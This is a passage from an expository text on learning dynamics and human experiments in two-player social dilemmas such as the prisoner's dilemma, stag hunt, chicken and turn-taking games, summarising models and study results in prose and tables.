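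A few prisoner's dilemmas also have a finite end point. In these games, T is only slightly above R, so a partner is more likely to try cooperating when the learner cooperates, and the benefit of occasional cooperation makes up for the loss.

Noise can also be an advantage under learning rules other than introspection. Couto and colleagues tried four such rules and found games with a finite end point under each, most often chicken games and stag hunts. They also found this advantage in public goods games with three players.

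### Learning from the whole record

Introspection uses only the current round. *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2017) studied a more general model, experience-weighted attraction learning, in which each action has a score that accumulates its past payoffs. Memory loss α sets how fast old payoffs fade, and sensitivity β sets how strongly the player favours the action with the higher score. The parameter δ is the weight on forgone payoffs, which the player would have earned with the other action. A fourth parameter sets whether scores behave more like totals or averages. Best-reply learning and the replicator equation for two populations are special cases of this model.

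Their main analysis gives forgone payoffs full weight (δ = 1) and replaces chance by averages, as if players met many times between updates. Symmetric games and many others then depend on the ratio β/α and on two combinations of payoffs:

A = [(R - T) + (P - S)] / 4 and B = [(R - T) - (P - S)] / 4.

A measures how much the better reply depends on the partner's action, and B measures how much better one action is on average. In harmony and the prisoner's dilemma, B is larger than A in magnitude, and learning leads to a single point. In coordination and anti-coordination games, A is larger, and learning can lead to either of two points.

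How close these points come to an equilibrium depends on β/α. Players who forget quickly or respond weakly choose almost at random in every class. In the example chicken game, both cooperate half the time as long as β is less than five times α. Above that ratio this pattern becomes unstable, and one player drifts towards cooperation and the other towards defection.

Pangallo and colleagues treat coordination and anti-coordination games as nearly the same because the labels on actions do not matter to such learners. Swapping the names of the second player's actions, but not the first's, turns "do the opposite" into "do the same". This works only for two separate players. When strangers come from a single population, one cannot rename the actions of only half of them, and the two classes then behave in opposite ways.

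Some inattention (a low β/α) helps cooperation in a stag hunt only where cooperation is the risk-dominant action, as in the milder game at (-0.2, 0.5). This is because the equations contain only the payoff differences R - T and P - S, so learning favours the risk-dominant action. In the example game that action is defection, and when β/α falls below about 6.2, the point near mutual cooperation disappears and only the one near mutual defection is left. Pangallo and colleagues suggest that inattention helps players reach the better of two equilibria because the point near the worse one disappears first, but this does not hold for every stag hunt.

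Learning fails to settle down only in games where one player wants to match and the other wants to differ, and no symmetric game is of this kind. The standard example is matching pennies, in which one player wins the other's coin if both show the same side and loses a coin otherwise. With α and β both at 0.8 and a stake of one coin, each player settles on showing either side with probability one half. If the stake is above 1.22 coins, the players overreact to each other and their play keeps cycling. In related games, play can become chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow until the resulting paths are unrelated.

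### Learning only from one's own payoffs

Earlier models of learning in social dilemmas did not assume that players know what the other action would have earned. In the Bush-Mosteller model, which psychologists developed in the 1950s, a player becomes more likely to repeat an action after a payoff above an aspiration level, and less likely after one below it. Flache and Macy (2002) combined this model with Roth and Erev's in a general theory of reinforcement learning. Both models predict what Flache and Macy call stochastic collusion, in which players' choices vary randomly until a chance run of mutual cooperation reinforces itself.

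Suppose that two players of the example prisoner's dilemma aspire to 0.35, the average of the four payoffs, and that each satisfying round halves the chance that a player switches actions. If both start by cooperating half the time, the chance that they cooperate in the first round and never stop is about 8%. If they fail, mutual defection pays both less than they aspire to, so they keep trying.

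Pangallo and colleagues' model shows how much this depends on forgone payoffs. With perfect memory, mutual cooperation is stable if δT is below R. A player who gives forgone payoffs half their weight values defecting on a cooperator at 0.7 in the example prisoner's dilemma, less than the 1 from cooperating, and so does not switch. Applying their conditions to the six example games, with δ above zero, gives:

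| Game | Mutual cooperation is stable | One cooperates, one defects is stable | Mutual defection is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | δ below 0.71 | Never | Always |
| Stag hunt | Always | Never | Always |
| Chicken | δ below 0.71 | Always | Never |
| Harmony | Always | δ below 0.5 | Never |
| Leader | δ below 0.5 | Always | Never |
| Hero | δ below 0.67 | Always | Never |

At δ = 1, the stable outcomes are exactly the strict equilibria. When δ is lower, the prisoner's dilemma also has a stable cooperative outcome, while players in the harmony game can get stuck with one of them defecting.

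The zero point of the payoffs also matters, as it did for hubs in networks. Adding 2 to every payoff in the harmony game makes even mutual defection stable when δ is below 0.83, because players who learn only from their own payoffs can settle on any outcome where these are high enough.

### Trying out each action

Players may also test each action one or more times against new partners and adopt the one with the higher average payoff. Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich (2021) showed that populations that learn this way can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. If players test each action once, defection takes over. If they test each action two or more times and the gain from defecting is not too large, the population always settles at a cooperation rate between 28% and 50%.

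The game at (-0.2, 1.2) shows why. When cooperators are rare, two trials of defection usually earn 0. Two trials of cooperation average 0.4 if just one of the partners cooperates, which is enough to make cooperation look better. With two trials each, cooperation grows until it reaches 28%.

Bairagya and Chakraborty (2025), in *Coordinating cooperation in stag-hunt game*, found that sampling can also help cooperation in coordination games. They assume that people would rather be cheated than cheat, which puts T below S and turns the stag hunt into the game of the two friends choosing a café. If a share x of partners cooperates, a player who tries each action once prefers cooperation with probability x(2 - x), which is above x unless x is 0 or 1. Cooperation therefore spreads from any positive share. Fully rational players cannot invade a population of samplers, and for most payoffs samplers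 can invade a population of fully rational players. But the result relies on the changed payoffs, which already make cooperation risk dominant. In the original stag hunt, a single trial of each action favours cooperation with probability x, so sampling does not increase its share.

None of these learners plans beyond the current round. *Learning with repeated-game strategies* (Ioannou and Romero, 2014) instead simulates players who use a version of experience-weighted attraction learning to choose a strategy for the whole repeated game. The most common strategy was grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma, and win-stay, lose-shift or grim trigger in the stag hunt and chicken. In the battle of the sexes, where the players prefer different equilibria as in leader and hero, pairs most often learned to alternate. Pairs usually cooperated if they settled quickly, but usually did not if they took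 very long.

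## What do people do in the different classes?

Unlike the individuals in most evolutionary models, people can see the payoffs before they choose, and they may care about more than their own earnings. Experiments can show whether the class of a game still predicts how often people cooperate, and whether pairs who meet repeatedly find the pattern of choices that earns them the most.

### A new game every round

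For *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games* (2016), Poncela-Casasnovas, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues recruited 541 people at a games festival in Barcelona. Each person played between 13 and 18 rounds on a tablet, with a new anonymous partner and new payoffs every round. R was always 10 and P always 5, while the software drew S from 0 to 10 and T from 5 to 15. Rescaled, S ran from -1 to 1 and T from 0 to 2, so the experiment included no leader or hero games. The two actions appeared as randomly chosen colours. Subjects' points earned them tickets in a lottery for shopping vouchers.

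| Class | Cooperation observed | Average over the symmetric equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 29% | 0% |
| Chicken | 40% | 50% |
| Stag hunt | 46% | 50% |
| Harmony | 80% | 100% |

People cooperated most in games where cooperation is dominant and least where defection is dominant, but many chose the dominated action in both cases. With 121 possible games and at most 18 rounds, subjects could learn little about any one game, so these rates show how people approach an unfamiliar game rather than where a population would settle. But students who played a single hawk-dove game continuously reached the predicted mixture within seconds.

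### Five types of player

Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues then described each subject by four numbers, the subject's rates of cooperation in the four classes. An algorithm grouped subjects with similar numbers, without any theory about which types to expect. It found five groups:

| Type | Share of subjects | Approximate rule |
|---|---|---|
| Envious | 30% | Cooperate only if S is at least as high as T |
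| Pessimist | 21% | Cooperate if S is above P |
| Optimist | 20% | Cooperate if R is above T |
| Trustful | 17% | Almost always cooperate |
| Undefined | 12% | Cooperate about half the time in every game |

Pessimists choose the action whose worst payoff is higher, and optimists choose the action with the highest possible payoff. Each group therefore uses only one half of the two-sign test. Optimists cooperate in stag hunts and defect in chicken, while pessimists do the reverse.

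These differences cancel out in the average because the two groups are almost equal in size. Across all subjects, the rate of cooperation depended mainly on S - T, and stag hunts and chicken games with the same S - T had similar rates. The average therefore does not show that two-fifths of the subjects treated the two classes as opposites.

The groups do not seem to be an accident of the method. They disappeared when the researchers shuffled the choices among subjects, but the algorithm still found five groups with more than half of the subjects left out. The groups' rules also roughly match the overall results. If every subject had followed their group's rule exactly, they would have cooperated in 23% of prisoner's dilemmas, 44% of chicken games, 43% of stag hunts and 87% of harmony games.

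### Why do people defect in harmony games?

One in five choices in the harmony games was to defect, although cooperation is dominant. Distrust cannot justify this, because cooperating earns more whatever the partner does. Caution cannot explain it either, because a cooperator earns at least S, which is more than the P that a defector risks. The pessimists, the most cautious subjects, mostly cooperated in these games.

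Envy fits the pattern better. In the example harmony game at (0.4, 0.5), a cooperator who meets a defector earns 0.1 less than the partner. A player who defects never earns less than the partner, but defecting lowers the player's own payoff by 0.5 against a cooperator and by 0.4 against a defector. When the two values are swapped, at (0.5, 0.4), a cooperator never earns less than the partner. The envious group defected in games like the first and cooperated in games like the second.

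Confused subjects would probably defect about equally often in both kinds of harmony game, as the undefined group did. Some subjects were probably confused, since cooperation in harmony games rose slightly over the rounds. Based on the sizes of the groups, the envious rule accounts for roughly 7 of the 20 percentage points of defection, since S is below T in six of the 25 harmony games. The undefined group accounts for about 6, and choices that do not fit the subject's own type account for the other 7.

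However, a mistake in reasoning could lead to the same choices as envy. A subject who assumes that the partner will do the opposite compares S with T, as an envious subject would. A symmetric game cannot separate the two explanations, because T is both what a player earns by defecting on a cooperator and what the partner earns by doing the same. An experiment would have to change the partner's payoffs without changing the player's. The setting may also have encouraged rivalry, since the instructions called the other players opponents and promised more raffle tickets for more points.

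### Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma with a fixed partner

In *Human cooperation in social dilemmas* (Kümmerli, Colliard and colleagues, 2007), 96 students at the University of Lausanne each played 12 rounds with the same anonymous partner. They believed the game could end after any round. Half of the 48 pairs played a prisoner's dilemma at (-0.33, 1.33), and the other half played a chicken game at (0.5, 1.5). The four highest earners in each game won between 10 and 40 Swiss francs.

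The students cooperated in 48% of their choices in chicken and 29% in the prisoner's dilemma. For strangers, theory predicts 50% in chicken and 0% in the prisoner's dilemma. Kümmerli and colleagues conclude that repetition raises cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but only maintains it in chicken.

The chicken game lies on the line S + T = 2R, where taking turns gives the same average payoff as full cooperation. The 48% cooperation rate is therefore hard to interpret on its own, because it could come from perfect turn-taking or from random choices.

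Students earned about 145 points per round, while either perfect turn-taking or full cooperation would have earned them 200. This implies that both players defected in about 27% of rounds, as often as two strangers would if each cooperated at random 48% of the time. Permanent punishment of defection could sustain full cooperation in this game if the chance of another round were at least one-half, but these inexperienced pairs rarely cooperated fully in 12 rounds.

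Kümmerli and colleagues also looked for two strategies, tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift, by checking what players did after they had defected and their partner had cooperated. Tit-for-tat then cooperates, while win-stay, lose-shift defects again. Nineteen students resembled tit-for-tat players and 32 resembled win-stay, lose-shift players, and both groups earned more than the remaining 45. The resemblance was incomplete because, after mutual cooperation, both strategies always cooperate, whereas the students in these two groups cooperated much less often.

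### Do people take turns in leader and hero?

In 2004 Lindsay Browning and Andrew Colman studied repeated games using a genetic algorithm, which selects, mutates and recombines strategies. Turn-taking evolved in games where it gives a higher payoff than mutual cooperation, even though the players could not communicate. But in Nowak's later simulations of leader and hero, populations with one-round memory fell into the Hold-trap.

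Few experiments have tested hero and leader directly. In *Information effects in two mixed‐motive games*, Guyer and Rapoport (1969) gave both games to pairs of inexperienced subjects. They measured cooperation by how often a pair reached an efficient outcome, in which the two players choose different actions, and by how these outcomes were distributed between the players. By this measure, pairs cooperated more in hero than in leader, and more in both games when each player knew the other's payoffs as well as their own. This makes sense because a player who sees only their own payoffs cannot tell that their partner wants the opposite role.

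The difference between the games is harder to explain. With the example payoffs, strangers who randomise independently at the mixed equilibrium would choose different actions more often in leader (48% of meetings) than in hero (32%), but the size and direction of this difference depend on the exact payoffs.

Later experiments often use a simpler game in which two players each demand a large or a small prize. They get what they asked for if their demands differ and nothing if they match. R therefore equals P, which puts the game on the border between leader and hero. Which of the two it resembles depends on which action is called "cooperate".

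Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers (2012), in *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games*, tested this game with 62 students at the California Institute of Technology. The large prize was 30 points, and the small one was 10 points, or 1 point in one session. Each student played ten matches, which either lasted 20 rounds or had a one-in-12 chance of ending after each round. After a pair first chose different prizes, they did so again in 93% of the remaining rounds, mostly by taking turns getting the large one. Romero and Zhang (2018), in *Normative conflict and history dependence in repeated coordination games*, report turn-taking in more than 80% of these matches. They also cite experiments in which up to 60% of pairs failed to coordinate when they met only once.

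If early payoffs count for more, simple rotation slightly favours whoever gets the large prize first. A fairer plan gives the large prize each time to the player who is behind, which produces the order A, B, B, A, B, A, A, B when players are very patient. In one session, Kuzmics and colleagues showed players the difference between their totals to encourage this order, but simple rotation was the common pattern in all sessions.

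People sometimes keep fixed roles instead of taking turns. *Human and macaque pairs employ different coordination strategies* describes a battle of the sexes game in which each player had a preferred colour and could see the partner's move. Ten of 19 human pairs took turns, either every round or in longer blocks. In the other nine, at least one player nearly always chose the same colour, and five of these pairs settled on one player's preferred colour.

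The high rate of turn-taking in the prize game may not carry over to leader and hero. When R equals P, the two matching outcomes are equally bad, so a pair has an obvious reason to avoid them. In the example leader game, two players who always cooperate earn 1 each, which may seem good enough that they don't look for the 1.75 they could get by taking turns.

### Taking turns when one action is dominant

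Turn-taking is harder to start in harmony games like the motorway game at (2, 0.5), because the player who gives way would earn more by taking the dominant action. Two experiments used games of this kind, in which "cooperating" means choosing the good fishing spot, or its equivalent, and giving way means choosing the bad one.

*Learning, Teaching, and Turn Taking in the Repeated Assignment Game* (Cason, Lau and Mui, 2012) studied 192 students at the University of Hong Kong. Each student played seven matches against different partners, and after each round there was a 90% chance of another. *Turn-Taking in Finitely Repeated Symmetric Games* (Sibly, Tisdell and Evans, 2015) had 16 pairs at the University of Tasmania play each game for 30 rounds, and the players knew which round was the last. Both studies compared a game of low conflict with one of high conflict, in which the two spots differ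 more in value. The table gives payoffs in the original points, with the rescaled games in the second column.

| Experiment | (S, T) | Payoff if neither gives way | Average from taking turns | Cost of giving way alone | Turn-taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cason and colleagues, low conflict | (2.75, 0.75) | 49 | 70 | 7 | 40% of matches |
| Cason and colleagues, high conflict | (2.2, 0.2) | 60 | 70 | 40 | 19% of matches |
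| Sibly and colleagues, low conflict | (1.82, 0.91) | 11 | 15 | 1 | 11 of 16 pairs |
| Sibly and colleagues, high conflict | (2.64, 0.09) | 11 | 15 | 10 | 9 of 16 pairs |

(The first two rates count only matches longer than four rounds.)

Greater conflict halved turn-taking in Hong Kong but made little difference in Tasmania. One reason may be that the high-conflict game in Hong Kong also had a smaller gain from taking turns, 10 points per round instead of 21. A player there who gave way once without success needed four rounds of turn-taking to recover the loss, compared with two and a half in Tasmania's high-conflict game, where pairs played 30 rounds. The Tasmanian samples were also small, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

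All four games lie above the line S + T = 2R, so they do not test the prediction that repetition can sustain regular defection in harmony games below it.

#### Who gives way first?

In Lau and Mui's theory, players choose at random until their actions differ. Students in Kuzmics and colleagues' prize game came close to this, demanding the two prizes about equally often before their first success. If both players expect to take turns afterwards, getting the large prize first is worth little, so neither has much reason to insist on it.

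Where one action is dominant, one player usually volunteers to give way first. Cason and colleagues recorded 145 matches with turn-taking. In 57 of them, one player gave way in the first round, the other did so in the second, and they kept alternating. Some volunteers had to wait longer for their partner to join in. In one match, a player alternated for 11 rounds while the partner kept taking the better position, and the partner started to alternate only after the first player had apparently given up.

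Experience made turn-taking much more common. Cason and colleagues compared pairs according to how many members had taken turns in an earlier match:

| Members with experience of turn-taking | Low conflict | High conflict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 7% |
| One | 28% | 24% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

When only one member of a pair had taken turns before, that person started the alternation in 29 of 42 cases. Cason and colleagues interpret this as teaching. Some of the difference may instead reflect personality, because people who are willing to give way are more likely to have taken turns before. But personality alone cannot explain why turn-taking rose during the session, since the same people took part throughout. It rose from 18% of first matches to 52% of the last two in the low-conflict game, and from 4% to 24% in the high-conflict game.

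### What prevents turn-taking?

Turn-taking usually failed because players refused to give way. In only 9 of the 664 matches in Hong Kong did it start and then break down. Pairs that never took turns chose the dominant action 93% of the time. In Tasmania, every pair that failed to take turns without communication had at least one player who demanded the better outcome in at least three-quarters of the rounds, and a few players did so in all 30.

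Sibly and colleagues attribute these refusals to competitive players, who dislike earning less than their partner and resemble the envious type in Barcelona. But when pairs could send each other messages, turn-taking rose to all 16 pairs in both harmony games, and from 10 to 15 of 16 pairs in a version of the prize game. If a fixed desire to beat the partner caused the refusals, messages should not have removed nearly all of them. Many players may instead have been unsure whether their partner would return the favour.

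Without messages, 20 pairs took turns in the harmony games, although in theory a known last round should make turn-taking break down. Eleven of these pairs stopped taking turns only in the last or second-last round. In the other nine, one player still gave way in the last round, when the partner could no longer return the favour.

Pairs find it harder to coordinate when one player stands to gain more than the other. Romero and Zhang had 144 subjects play five repeated battle of the sexes games, with a 99% chance of another round after each one. In most of these games, one player's preferred outcome was worth two to five times as much as the other's. Taking turns then gave each player their preferred outcome equally often but left their payoffs unequal, while equal payoffs required a more complicated rotation. Pairs in these unequal games coordinated in fewer than half of cases. Most of those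 that succeeded chose equal payoffs or a compromise between equality and the highest total payoff.

Players also need a common signal for when to swap. Rounds provide one, but in *Taking Turns in Continuous Time*, Zhao (2021) studied a battle of the sexes without rounds, where players could change their action at any moment. A signal that changed at intervals and did not affect payoffs greatly helped them coordinate and alternate.

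If taking turns would waste good opportunities, people may instead cooperate by acting only when an opportunity is valuable to them. Kaplan and Ruffle (2011), in *Which Way to Cooperate*, gave each player in a pair a private number from 1 to 5 in every round. A player who entered alone earned that number, and a player who stayed out earned nothing. If both entered, each earned a third of their number. Entering was dominant, but the pair earned more in total if only one of them entered. Taking turns would have earned a pair 3 points per round on average, slightly more than the 2.88 from both players entering only with a 3, 4 or 5.

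The 124 students at Ben-Gurion University played 80 rounds with a fixed partner. Among the 62 who learned their partner's number after each round, the second rule best described 39, and only one pair took turns. Kaplan and Ruffle then added 100 to every number, so that all opportunities were worth nearly the same. At least 95% of the players who cooperated now took turns.
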